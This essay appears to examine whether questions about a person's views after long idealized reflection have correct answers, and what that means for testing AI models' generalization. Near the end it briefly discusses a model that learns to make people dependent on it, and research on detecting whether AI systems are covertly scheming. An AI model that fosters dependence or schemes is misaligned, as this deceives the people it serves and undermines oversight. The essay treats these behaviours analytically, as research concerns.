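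Ten years is also the longest horizon in ForecastBench. If Ruth gives up her job to study animal ethics for that long, her view at the end is a late answer. But she will probably keep her job, and then the question is what she would have concluded. People can reasonably disagree about which category that answer belongs in.

Philosophers have argued over a much simpler question of this kind. If the composers Georges Bizet and Giuseppe Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems better. Robert Stalnaker attributed such cases to semantic vagueness, which would make it indeterminate which answer is true. Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, argues for a purely epistemic explanation instead. Ruth's conclusions after ten years might depend on which teacher she studied with, or on whether one of her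 parents fell ill and was saved by a drug that researchers had tested on pigs. If her studies could just as easily have gone either way, Stalnaker's approach suggests that there may be no fact about what she would have concluded. On an epistemic approach, the difficulty may only be that nobody can tell.

The dispute is harder to avoid with a thousand years of reflection, because no actual Ruth will ever finish and report an answer. If someone specified every detail of the procedure, such as the order in which the copies of Ruth read things, there might be a fact about the output. That fact would be unobtainable, or perhaps only very late if people eventually learned to simulate Ruth exactly. But "a thousand years of reflection" does not specify any of those details. People who think deep reflection is indeterminate doubt that anything about Ruth makes one complete specification the right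 one. In their view, the question has several equally good answers, or is undecided until someone chooses a specification. Someone who expects every reasonable specification to lead to the same verdict would say there is one answer, which is unobtainable.

### Late feedback and absent feedback

When an answer will come late, people can often grade something similar while they wait. Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses this to distinguish futurism from ethics in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. In 2025 nobody could easily check the predictions in AI 2027, a forecast about the development of AI, but people could grade forecasts with shorter horizons or older forecasts whose dates had passed. Similarly, developers cannot directly test an argument that a powerful new model is safe to release before they release it, but they can see how well such arguments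 have held up for releases where less was at stake. Carlsmith suggests that in philosophy, and especially in ethics, people never get empirical feedback of this kind.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith grouped philosophy with futurism and some political debate as "conceptual research", in which people think, argue and reach a view but do not get to see the answer. He thought these subjects, including ethics, had made some progress but had far more persistent disagreement than the empirical sciences. In his 2026 essay, he adds that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than the others because it is even less empirical.

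Researchers already grade answers to similar questions when the correct answers are late. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange and built AI validators to filter out wrong answers before people checked the rest. The best model's answers passed this filter on only 15% of the questions, and people have since confirmed that some of those answers are correct. Nie and colleagues tested the validators' reliability on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. If Carlsmith is right, nobody could make such an exam for ethics, because there would be no uncontroversial way to decide which answers are correct.

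Carlsmith accepts that people can learn how ethical thinking changes and where a consensus forms, but he says that whether the consensus is right is a different question. This distinction applies to the possible objection that ethics does get feedback, only slowly. On that view, someone who argued against slavery in 1750 seems to have been proved right because almost everyone now condemns it.

A consensus can form because people learned more and argued well, or through conquest or propaganda. To treat later agreement as a sign of correctness, one has to decide which of these happened, and deciding whether people changed their minds for good moral reasons already takes moral judgment. Checking an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse takes no such judgment, because the prediction is right if the eclipse happens, whatever people later believe about astronomy.

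The reply does better when the question is about output. If a model predicts Ruth's opinion after a week from her opinion after an hour, or what people will think in 2050 from what they think today, the later opinion is the right thing to score it against, because that is what the model is predicting. Developers could even run backtests in which a model sees only texts written before 1800 and predicts which common practices people would later condemn. A high score would show that the model is good at predicting how people's moral views change, but not that any of the changes were improvements. Carlsmith's contrast therefore applies most clearly to authority. When the reflection is short enough for someone to carry out, the output question has more in common with futurism.

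Some philosophers would say that moral truth is whatever people would agree on after enough reflection. They could treat today's consensus as an early and unreliable sample of the ground truth. But they would have to explain why the last few centuries, despite their wars and accidents, resemble the reflection they have in mind.

### What "no ground truth" usually means

When machine learning researchers say that ground truth is missing, they usually mean that answers exist but nobody has access to them. Burns and colleagues write that nobody will have access to ground truth for superhuman tasks, which suggests that it would still exist. Nie and colleagues describe their unsolved questions as lacking ground-truth answers. But they started with about three million unanswered questions and used AI models to filter for those that were well defined, solvable in principle and objective. Nobody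 had answers to the remaining questions, but the researchers chose them because they expected answers to exist.

Researchers have a practical reason to choose questions whose answers are late or expensive to find. They can wait for the answer, pay experts, or test their method on a similar question. None of these produces a single correct answer to a question that has none, so people who build benchmarks tend to discard indeterminate questions.

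In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study AI systems that rate text for qualities such as helpfulness and toxicity. They argue that many items have no "gold label", or single correct rating, because people can reasonably disagree. This affects which system a developer chooses. When they compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, the model selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several correct ratings. They had also pointed out in 2024 that developers cannot simply discard every ambiguous question, since many people consider judgments about safety and harm inherently subjective.

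Philosophers more often doubt whether there is an answer at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes questions that people lack the means to answer from questions that are themselves incomplete. According to the encyclopedia, incomplete questions are likely to arise in unfamiliar situations, because people do not develop criteria for decisions they have never had to make. A philosopher who says that ethics has no ground truth may mean that moral questions are incomplete in this way, or that nothing makes a moral answer correct until people adopt some standard. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, which is Ruth's subject.

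## The argument that deep reflection has no single correct answer

Philosophers have raised several objections to the idea that a person's real values are the ones an idealized version of that person would hold. Together, these objections make an argument that there is no single correct answer to what Ruth would think about pig experiments after a thousand years of reflection. It has four premises:

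1. No independent standard settles which conclusion her reflection ought to reach.
2. No idealization procedure has a better claim than all the others.
3. Admissible procedures, meaning those that Ruth has no settled ground for rejecting, lead to different conclusions.
4. The approval of her idealized self does not show which procedure was the right one.

The argument needs all four. If any of them is false, there may be a correct answer after all.

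### No independent standard

The argument is against a view that Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism in a 2021 essay. On this view, something is valuable for a person because she would value it after a suitable idealization. An idealizing subjectivist thinks a pig's pain matters as much as it does, for Ruth, because her copies would eventually conclude that it does. Someone who rejects the view could agree that the copies would reach this conclusion, but think they would be noticing how much the pain had mattered all along.

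Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who believes this would care more about the idealized conclusion than the present one. He gives the example of a watch, whose battery people keep charged because the time does not depend on the watch and a charged watch shows it more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, that reason would disappear. Similarly, someone who believes in an independent truth about pigs has an obvious reason to want Ruth to read more before she decides, but someone who believes that Ruth's attitudes make the answer true needs another reason to prefer the attitudes she would have in a thousand years.

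One possible reason to idealize attitudes is that doing so gives more plausible results. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. It seems wrong to say that he has a reason to drink it. Enoch replies that a theory needs some motivation besides getting the expected results. Another possible reason is that people already trust their desires more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks they do so because they assume there is something to get right. But he concedes that his objection fails against anyone who openly proposes to replace the ordinary notion of value with a similar one.

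In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) offers a reason for idealizing that he thinks Enoch overlooked. He describes a careful test of which ice cream flavor someone likes best. The testers might ask the taster to rinse between flavors, be equally hungry for each, and try them in different orders. They can see why these precautions help without knowing the person's favorite in advance, because the aim is to give an accurate impression of each flavor. Sobel thinks idealization has the same aim. A person who wants something only because she is wrong about it wants the thing as she imagines it, and in that sense does not really want the thing itself.

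If he is right, an independent standard applies to Ruth's reflection when it corrects her belief that the pigs were unconscious, but not when it changes how much weight she gives their pain. Sobel's argument gives subjectivists a reason to prefer informed desires, but it does not cover how an informed person should settle conflicts among them. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

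Carlsmith illustrates the remaining problem with Clippy, an imaginary robot that wants as many paperclips as possible. If its programmers wrote this goal in one place in its software, more information would make Clippy better at producing paperclips, and anyone could check that a smarter version still had the same goal. Human values aren't written in one place like this. Someone may believe that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. She has to give up one of these beliefs, and more facts may not tell her which. An idealization procedure is meant to work out what her values are, so it can't start from a finished version of them.

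A similar difficulty arises for AI systems that learn their goals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that learning requires a measure of error, which compares how things are with how they should be. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because having one usually helped it win. But a system that tried to correct its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, would need another goal to measure the error against, and that other goal would then be the final one. Petersen thinks blending many simpler values might avoid this problem. He also discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system's goal is to realize whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The system can keep improving its guesses because the contents of the envelope never change. Developers who wanted to score a model on Ruth's thousand-year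 view would also need a fixed answer to compare it with, and subjectivists deny that one exists before someone has settled on a procedure.

Moral realists reject the premise. They think experiments on pigs are either permissible or not, whatever Ruth or her copies would conclude. If they are right, the moral question has a single correct answer, but developers may be no better off, because they may have no way to find it. The essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* considers the possibility that people ought to maximize the amount of helium gas, whether or not any human could ever care about it. Philosophers would be unlikely to discover such a truth, because they rely on intuitions that reflect human concerns. Even a much less strange moral truth would be useless as an answer key if nobody could discover it.

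Also, realism is the view that there is a truth about pigs, which is a slightly different matter from what Ruth would endorse after reflection. Even if there is such a truth, her copies could think for a thousand years and still get it wrong. A system that acted on Ruth's extrapolated endorsement would then follow her mistake.

### No privileged procedure

Even without an independent standard, the correct answer might be the output of one special procedure. Sobel notes that the most influential accounts use full information, in which the idealized person knows all the relevant facts and what it would be like to live through each option.

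Carlsmith doubts that this change is as modest as it sounds. A being with full information would need a memory and an intelligence far beyond any human's, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He says the patterns are a little like happiness but probably aren't conscious, and that he cannot explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith. If Carlsmith created a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe would call it a terrible mistake. It is hard to say what would settle whether galaxy Joe has seen something of enormous value or now has as little to do with Carlsmith's values as Clippy does.

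The same doubt arises on a smaller scale whenever an experience changes someone's values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any false statements or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would make him an egoist may regard it as brainwashing, but if he reads it, he will regard it as an insight. He would have to know which description is right to decide whether reading the novel belongs in his idealization procedure.

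One possible test is whether the same method could have persuaded people of any conclusion. An orator who could convince an audience of anything is a suspicious source of values. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few regard that as manipulation. The novel passes the test because it persuades people through its particular content, but the altruist may still not want to read it.

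Another suggestion is to use whatever methods of reasoning work in subjects that have right answers, such as physics and mathematics. This resembles the hope behind the easy-to-hard experiments. Carlsmith objects that the reason for using a method in physics may not apply to values. Physicists may favor simple theories because the truth in physics is often simple, but that is no reason to favor simple moral theories if there is no independent moral truth for them to match.

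Ruth could instead rely on her own standards for good reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition does something like this when it asks what people would want if they were closer to the people they wish they were. Carlsmith has three worries about this approach:

- People can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Ruth might respect both the person who decides with a cool head and the person who has spent a week with the pigs.
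- It is unclear why her preferences about reflection should overrule her other preferences. If she wants to be consistent and also wants to keep two convictions that conflict, consistency is only one of the things she wants.
- Her standards might be mistaken. If she preferred a procedure that never required her to find out whether the pigs were awake, most people would say that she had chosen badly, but a theory that gives her present standards the final say has no room for that criticism.

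The most direct reply is to pick a procedure and write it down. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) does this for Bostrom's idea of specifying an AI system's goal through a process for working out values instead of listing the values themselves. The process starts with an emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular human mind. The emulated person lives in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources, thinks for as long as necessary, and decides on a set of values. Christiano wanted the definition to be precise enough that a program could in principle compute the result, even if it would take an absurdly long time to run. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post about the proposal, notes that the process might output only a single number, which the AI system then tries to control.

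A complete definition of this kind has a single output, even if nobody could obtain it, but it leaves open whether Ruth should accept that output. Christiano did not think his proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, though he thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He later said that the hypothetical people in it might be so unlike real people that they reached bad conclusions. Others have suggested that social pressure could distort the emulated people's thinking, or that the environment could twist them in ways no one can yet predict. These worries make sense only if the output can be wrong, which would be impossible if the definition determined what is right for Ruth.

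The emulated people could take precautions, such as isolating anyone who explores a dangerous idea and examining them from outside. Ruth might trust the resulting procedure more. But other people could write down other precise procedures, with a different number of copies or different rules for ending an argument, and precision would be no reason to choose one over the others. Choosing one would create an answer by decision, as the library director did with the fine for sewing machines.

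### Admissible procedures that disagree

The argument depends on reasonable procedures reaching different verdicts, because if they all agreed, Ruth would not need to choose between them. Hypnosis or a blow to the head could also give her different values, but that is not enough, because she has settled grounds for rejecting both. She might have no such grounds for deciding whether the research farm or the children's hospital should come first.

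A procedure is path dependent if its conclusion depends on the order in which things happen. An example from Sobel shows why path dependence may be hard to avoid. A fully informed person would need to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, but after one kiss she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, Ruth can try either the farm or the hospital first, but not both. Sobel accepts that his argument for idealization loses its force to the extent that a procedure cannot accurately forecast every option.

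Copying Ruth would help up to a point. One copy could visit the farm and another the hospital, so that neither arrived already influenced by the other visit. But the copies would have to combine what they had learned, though neither would have had the other's experience. If they disagreed, they would need a rule for reaching a joint verdict, and the choice of rule could affect the result.

Connie Rosati published an influential criticism of full information accounts in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati claims, among other things, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that Rosati worried that becoming fully informed might change a person so much that the new person's judgments would have no authority for the original one. Rosati also argued that these accounts identify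 a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can count among her motivations. If Ruth wants to be someone who takes suffering seriously, her idealized self can start from that wish as well as from her present opinion about pigs. This partly answers Rosati's point about ideals, but Ruth may have several ideals that conflict.

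Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that this is the normal situation. The main example is Greenie, a woman who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and cares very strongly about the environment. Her values would fit the life of a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York, or a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology. They might also fit that of an eco-terrorist who finds the planning stimulating and gets on well with the other terrorists.

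Perhaps a single ideal Greenie could imagine all these lives and compare them, but would find several equally attractive. Or perhaps no single mind could imagine them all, and she has several ideal selves who disagree about what is good for her. The conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life. In both cases, the facts about Greenie today don't settle what is good for her.

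Horne considers several ways to break the tie:

- Greenie could follow the ideal self whose values are the most coherent. But coherence is part of what makes a self ideal, so all the candidates already have it.
- She could follow the one most like her present self. Several may be equally similar, and the result may depend on whether one counts her values by number, strength or how long she has held them. It is also odd to value similarity to someone whose ignorance and mistakes were the reason for idealizing in the first place.
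- The ideal selves could vote. Horne suspects that moderate options would tend to win and is fairly confident that some voting rule could deal with the ties. But the result would be so complicated that Greenie could not work it out, and she might have no motivation to act on it if she did.

Horne prefers a fourth solution, which treats Greenie's ideal selves as candidates for the job of trustee. Greenie should do what her trustee would want, and her trustee is the ideal self her present self would choose if she knew about all of them. Horne acknowledges that the problem remains if there is no fact about which one she would choose. There may well be no such fact, since Greenie would be considering a huge number of possible selves and might be swayed by which ones she met first.

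Greenie's case is more convincing about careers than about morality. Few people expect a single correct answer to whether someone should become a biologist or a banker, and all of Greenie's ideal selves care about the environment. Ruth's possible selves could take up equally varied careers and still agree about pigs. To show that her question about pigs has no single correct answer, someone would have to give a reason to expect those selves to disagree about it.

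### Counterfactuals that nothing settles

Suppose Ruth's admissible procedures disagree, and nothing about her favors one over another. Philosophers have competing accounts of such cases. A common approach to a sentence such as "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is to consider the closest worlds, meaning the possible worlds where the two composers are compatriots and which are otherwise most like the actual world. Shaffer observes that a world where both are Italian and a world where both are French seem equally close.

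David Lewis held that "Bizet would have been Italian" is true only if Bizet is Italian in all of the closest possible worlds. He is Italian in some of them and French in others, so both this sentence and "Bizet would not have been Italian" are false.

Robert Stalnaker, by contrast, assumed that there is always a single closest world. When nothing determines which world that is, one can consider each way of breaking the tie. A sentence is true if it comes out true every time, false if it comes out false every time, and otherwise indeterminate. On his account, both sentences about Bizet are indeterminate. But "Either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not have been" is true, because it holds however one breaks the tie. This is an instance of conditional excluded middle, a principle that Stalnaker defended and Lewis rejected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement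 to Counterfactuals*.

Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis, partly to preserve the principle that every statement is either true or false. He distinguishes denying that Bizet would have been Italian from asserting that Bizet would have been something else. *Illusions of Commutativity* (Todd, Rabern and Schwarz) notes that the two seem to mean the same thing in ordinary speech, and that this has made Stalnaker's principle more popular. But the principle implies that if nobody ever flips a coin, there is still a fact about how it would have landed, which many people find hard to believe.

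The two accounts lead to different answer keys for Ruth. Suppose her copies condemn the experiments in some of the closest worlds and accept them in others. On Lewis's account, developers should mark both "Ruth would condemn the experiments" and "Ruth would accept the experiments" as false. They would then have an answer key, but a model could get full marks without identifying any view as Ruth's. On Stalnaker's account, they should leave both statements unmarked.

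The accounts agree about anything that holds in all the closest worlds. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would both have been European, because that is true whether they were both French or both Italian.

### Whether reflection converges

The main reply to the claim that admissible procedures disagree is that they would eventually converge. Ruth might lean one way after a week at the farm and the other way after a week at the hospital, but in a thousand years her copies could visit both many times, learn how each had influenced them, and correct for it. Which place they visited first might then make no difference.

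The philosopher Michael Smith expects fully rational people to converge in their desires. In a passage that Horne quotes, Smith says deliberation changes what people want mainly by leading them to ask whether their desires are systematically justifiable. Horne thinks this is compatible with many different, equally coherent results. Christiano has said his approach is to let deliberation continue until one can expect it to have converged adequately. Some AI safety researchers go further and expect good reflection to lead to much the same result regardless of who starts it.

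Sharon Street describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are very strange but consistent. If such people are possible, careful reasoning alone does not lead everyone to the same values. This doesn't show that different procedures would lead one person to different values, since all of Ruth's copies start with her memories and temperament. Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical question. He guesses that different kinds of agents would disagree a great deal and that an individual's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where she started. He notes that in ordinary life people's values often depend on accidents, such as whom they meet and what that person likes to read.

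There is very little evidence either way. Nobody has observed a thousand years of reflection, and examples such as Greenie show that divergence is conceivable, not that it is likely. The reasons for expecting convergence are also incomplete. With more time, Ruth's copies can correct the effects of one experience, but they may also have more experiences that change their standards for correction.

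Convergence would not be enough to give the conclusion authority. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it infects every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All his procedures would then converge, but he might still think something had gone wrong. A subjectivist who wants to agree with him has to explain what standard the result fails to meet.

Some people argue that betting on convergence is reasonable anyway. If reflection converges, a person who ignores it misses the correct answer, and if it does not, no answer is better than another, so nothing is lost by making the bet. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this argument works only for people whose values are still largely open. Someone deeply committed to ending animal experiments could lose that commitment to a procedure whose result was partly arbitrary, a serious loss by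 her present values.

### Approval by the idealized self

An idealized self's approval does not confirm the procedure that produced it, because many procedures could pass that test. Ruth's copies might look back after a thousand years and say that their reflection had gone well. Carlsmith compares judging the procedure this way to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. If someone brainwashed Ruth into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful too, because, judged by her new values, she would otherwise have wasted her life on other things.

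She could ask for more thorough checks. In one of Carlsmith's versions, ten copies think for a thousand years, and they take each step of reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another level of checking. Each addition might catch a mistake that the last version missed, so there is no obvious place to stop.

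Christiano suggested a less ambitious approach in reply to the essay. A person can make a small improvement to her situation, such as removing an urgent danger, then let her slightly improved self choose the next small step, and so on. Under this approach, Ruth approves of each step before she takes it, using the values she has at the time, so she would refuse the first session of brainwashing even though she would be grateful for it afterwards.

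This is a better test than approval in hindsight, but it does not select a single procedure. Suppose that at each stage Ruth would be happy with either of two next steps. After ten stages there are 1,024 possible sequences, and she would have approved of every step in all of them. The sequences might all end in the same opinion about pigs, but the rule does not guarantee it. It also does not guarantee that Ruth today would approve of where any sequence ends, because a series of acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one.

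Christiano himself says that the approach soon loses its value, once people have fixed the most obvious problems and are left with hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. He adds that even the simple early steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and each way of improving her situation may strengthen some and weaken others.

Carlsmith concludes that people eventually have to choose, and that the choice partly creates their values. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. On this view, what Ruth would endorse after a thousand years of reflection is advice, and there is no answer to whether she should follow it until she decides.

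### Partial determinacy

Admissible procedures that give different answers to some questions may give the same answer to others. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as they can. If none of them would, he can say that doing these things would be a mistake for him without knowing which idealized self has the most authority.

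This suggests a more limited notion of a correct answer, partial determinacy, on which a question has an answer where all admissible procedures agree. If V(p, q) is the verdict that procedure p gives on question q, then

q has the answer v if and only if V(p, q) = v for every admissible procedure p

When the procedures disagree, the question is indeterminate. This rule resembles Stalnaker's treatment of ties, with admissible procedures in place of the ways of breaking a tie. It also resembles the coherence requirement in Yudkowsky's proposal, but it concerns agreement among one person's possible reflections rather than among different people.

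The table gives invented verdicts for three of Ruth's procedures, on the assumption that she has no others.

| Question | Farm first | Hospital first | Books only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a laboratory hurt pigs for no purpose? | No | No | No | No |
| May it skip anesthetic to save a little money? | No | No | No | No |
| May it use pigs to study a fatal disease if no other method would work? | No | Yes | Yes | Indeterminate |

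Two of the three questions have answers. If Ruth now thinks it is fine to skip the anesthetic, she is mistaken by the standard of all her own admissible procedures. Coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to correct this kind of mistake. Procedures can also give the same result for a comparison when they give different results for what is best. All three of Ruth's procedures might rank an experiment with ten pigs above an equally informative one with fifty, even if one of them would rule out both.

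The rule's result depends heavily on which procedures count as admissible. Adding a procedure can remove agreement but never create it, and one eccentric procedure is enough to remove it. If some admissible sequence of books would lead Ruth to see nothing wrong with hurting pigs for fun, then the first question in the table becomes indeterminate too. The rule could instead require agreement among 95% of procedures, but there is no obvious way to count them. A thousand procedures that differ only in what Ruth has for breakfast could outweigh one that differs in something important.

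Ruth might also reject a procedure because of its conclusion. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable, since someone who learns that her preferred way of reflecting would make her give up a cherished value may start to doubt it as a way of reflecting. But if she rejects every procedure whose conclusion she disagrees with, the remaining conclusions will agree only because she selected them for it. Partial determinacy is informative only if she has grounds for accepting or rejecting most procedures before she knows their conclusions.

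Given a reasonable set of procedures, partial determinacy allows some questions about deep reflection to have a correct answer, but it probably helps least with the difficult ones. People mostly want to know what they would think after long reflection when good arguments support different conclusions, and procedures are likely to give different answers to those questions. There could be exceptions, such as a practice that seems normal today but that every admissible procedure would lead people to condemn. Even then, nobody could run all the procedures to find out, so the answer would exist but couldn't be used to score a model.

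If the question is only what Ruth would endorse, the argument is compatible with moral realism, because her reflection might miss the moral truth. But the argument has to show that no procedure is privileged, and the objections to full information and to Ruth's own standards don't rule out a better candidate that someone has yet to think of. The claim about self-approval is easier to support, since it takes only two procedures that would lead Ruth to different conclusions and leave her approving of whichever one she had followed. Because some moral questions may have determinate answers even if others don't, the argument also has to show, for each question it calls indeterminate, that at least two admissible procedures give different answers. For most moral questions, including Ruth's, nobody has shown this.

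## Whether a missing answer makes generalization evidence irrelevant or only weaker

Suppose a training method produces models that solve eight-step arithmetic problems and accurately predict what people think after a week of reading. Developers then ask one of these models what Ruth would endorse after a thousand years of reflection. On one view, the method's record gives them no reason to trust the reply, because there is no correct answer. On another, it gives them some reason, but less than if they could check the reply. The two views rest on different assumptions about why the answer is missing, so each could be correct about some questions.

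### The case for irrelevance

The argument that the evidence is irrelevant has two premises:

1. The experiments support claims of the form "this method leads models to correct answers on hard questions".
2. Questions about deep reflection have no correct answers.

If both are true, there is no claim of this form about deep reflection for the experiments to support, so running more of them would not help.

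The library's fine for late sewing machines is a simpler case of the same kind. Even if a model has calculated ten thousand fines for late books without an error, that record is no evidence that the borrower owes six dollars until the director sets a rate for sewing machines. It may well support a forecast that the director will choose two dollars a day.

Similarly, experiments can support claims about a model's behavior without assuming that the question has a correct answer. Kordi and colleagues found that training at one level of difficulty helps less and less at more distant levels. Training on one-week opinions might therefore do little to shape a model's replies about a thousand years, and developers would want to know this even if no reply were correct.

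Premise 2 is also too sweeping. A question about deep reflection has an answer when all admissible procedures agree on it, and for most moral questions nobody has shown that they disagree. The argument works only for questions that are indeterminate.

*Value generalisation 2*, which Armstrong posted on the Alignment Forum in 2026, comes closest to stating the argument. He observes that people can test an empirical theory against the world and discard concepts that don't help, as scientists did with vitalism. But "there is no ground truth for testing values and preferences", and nobody would want an AI system to drop the concept of a human being from its values because it had learned to predict events atom by atom. Formal definitions and training data also don't settle how such concepts apply in every possible situation. He concludes that AI systems will by default extend human values badly,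 and that researchers should build in the ability to extend them well.

Armstrong still sees a use for tests, and he plans to set benchmarks for each stage of his research. When a commenter asked how anyone could verify that an AI system was meeting its moral goals, he replied that a good theory of generalization would let researchers test, and to some extent prove, that the system extends human values at least as well as any human would. This standard compares the system with people and does not require knowing the right answers for the distant future. By "no ground truth", he seems to mean that observation alone cannot settle questions of value, which is a weaker claim than premise 2.

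Armstrong also describes a small test based on the story that Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about a dispute over whether a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow", whom someone had grabbed by the neck, was human. The model's answer was yes, and it did not account for the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. Armstrong admits that his wording was misleading. But the test does have a correct answer, because a description either leaves out something important or it doesn't, even if the value judgment based on it has no single correct answer.

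*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a different reason to doubt that results on mathematics carry over to values. Imagine a model that has learned a false rule that the answer to a problem with logarithms usually starts with a 2. When it uses the rule to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, and a capable model can trace the error and drop the rule. Now imagine that trainers try to teach a model to be nice, and it also learns to make people dependent on it. Nothing in the world will show the model that this was a mistake, and if it reconsiders its desires, it will judge them by the desires it already has.

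This argument does not need premise 2, because the unwanted desire would persist even if the trainers' wishes had been definite. It applies most directly to what a system wants, whereas working out Ruth's conclusions means predicting them. But predictions about a thousand years would lack the same kind of correction, because nobody will see how they turned out.

### The case for weaker evidence

A question can have an answer even if nobody can observe it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they cannot check. For example, they know that stars still exist after receding beyond the observable universe, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with false signs of age.

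Astronomers believe in unseen stars partly because they understand what keeps a star burning, and that explanation doesn't depend on whether anyone on Earth can see the star. To make a similar inference about Ruth, developers would need to know how a model predicts one-week views and have some reason to think the same process would work for a thousand years.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that if moral truths depend on human attitudes, AI systems should find them more easily, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. This is plausible for circumstances that someone could arrange, such as a week at a research farm, but much less plausible for circumstances that nobody can bring about.

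The post describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that would put the "only weaker" argument into practice. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. Developers would then see which system does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and trust it on philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the best way of reasoning about checkable questions may not be the best for other questions, and that reaching a correct moral view may require starting with the right intuitions, but still calls this arguably the most promising plan. Bentham's Bulldog also gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. A reader of Forethought's newsletter sympathized with the objection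 and doubted the reply that no other plan could offer more assurance.

The plan suits moral truth better than extrapolated endorsement. It selects the way of reasoning that most often reaches the truth, but extrapolated endorsement depends on what Ruth would conclude by reasoning in her own way. If she gives her intuitions more weight than the selected system gives them, the system may reach a view that she never would. It might still predict her conclusions well, but its record in forecasting people would be better evidence of that than its record in physics.

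Someone who does not know whether a question has an answer can combine the two arguments. Let d be the probability that the question has a single correct answer, and a the probability that the model gives that answer if there is one. Then

P(the model's answer is correct) = d × a

If d is 0.5 and a is 0.6, the result is 0.3. New experiments might raise a to 0.9, and the result to 0.45. But however well the model generalizes, the result cannot exceed 0.5 unless d changes, and d depends on whether Ruth's admissible procedures agree.

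### Proxies that nobody can validate

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) discusses a similar difficulty in a field where the answers exist. The paper is about the plan to have AI agents take over alignment research. Such research has to establish, among other things, whether the next AI system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. That question has a true answer, but developers cannot safely find it by giving the system an opportunity to do serious harm.

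Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which developers want a system to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since developers can check those predictions. A model could become very good at predicting results and still design poor experiments, particularly if the existing tests do not measure honesty well. If developers cannot evaluate the true task, they cannot directly measure how far the skill carries over.

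The paper proposes that researchers either understand generalization well enough to predict performance on the true task without marking it, or find better ways to mark it, such as dividing it into smaller tasks that people can judge. Neither approach is ready yet. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that researchers lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in new environments. To help address this, they studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

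In Ruth's case, the proxy would be predicting her one-week views, and the true task would be predicting her thousand-year view. If that view exists but can't be obtained, both ways forward make sense in principle. If it is indeterminate, better marking can't help, because there is no right answer to mark against. A theory of generalization might still predict what the model would say, or even that the model would keep reasoning as it does about shorter periods, but it couldn't predict that the model would be right.

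Bowkis and colleagues also warn against reading too much into success on related tasks. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on feedback about it. The researchers think this explains why models already write well better than generalization from checkable tasks does, though some people expect such generalization to eventually make models good at tasks that are hard to check. A model that predicts one-week opinions well may similarly have learned from many accounts of people changing their minds, but no one has reflected for a thousand years, so there are no accounts of that to train on.

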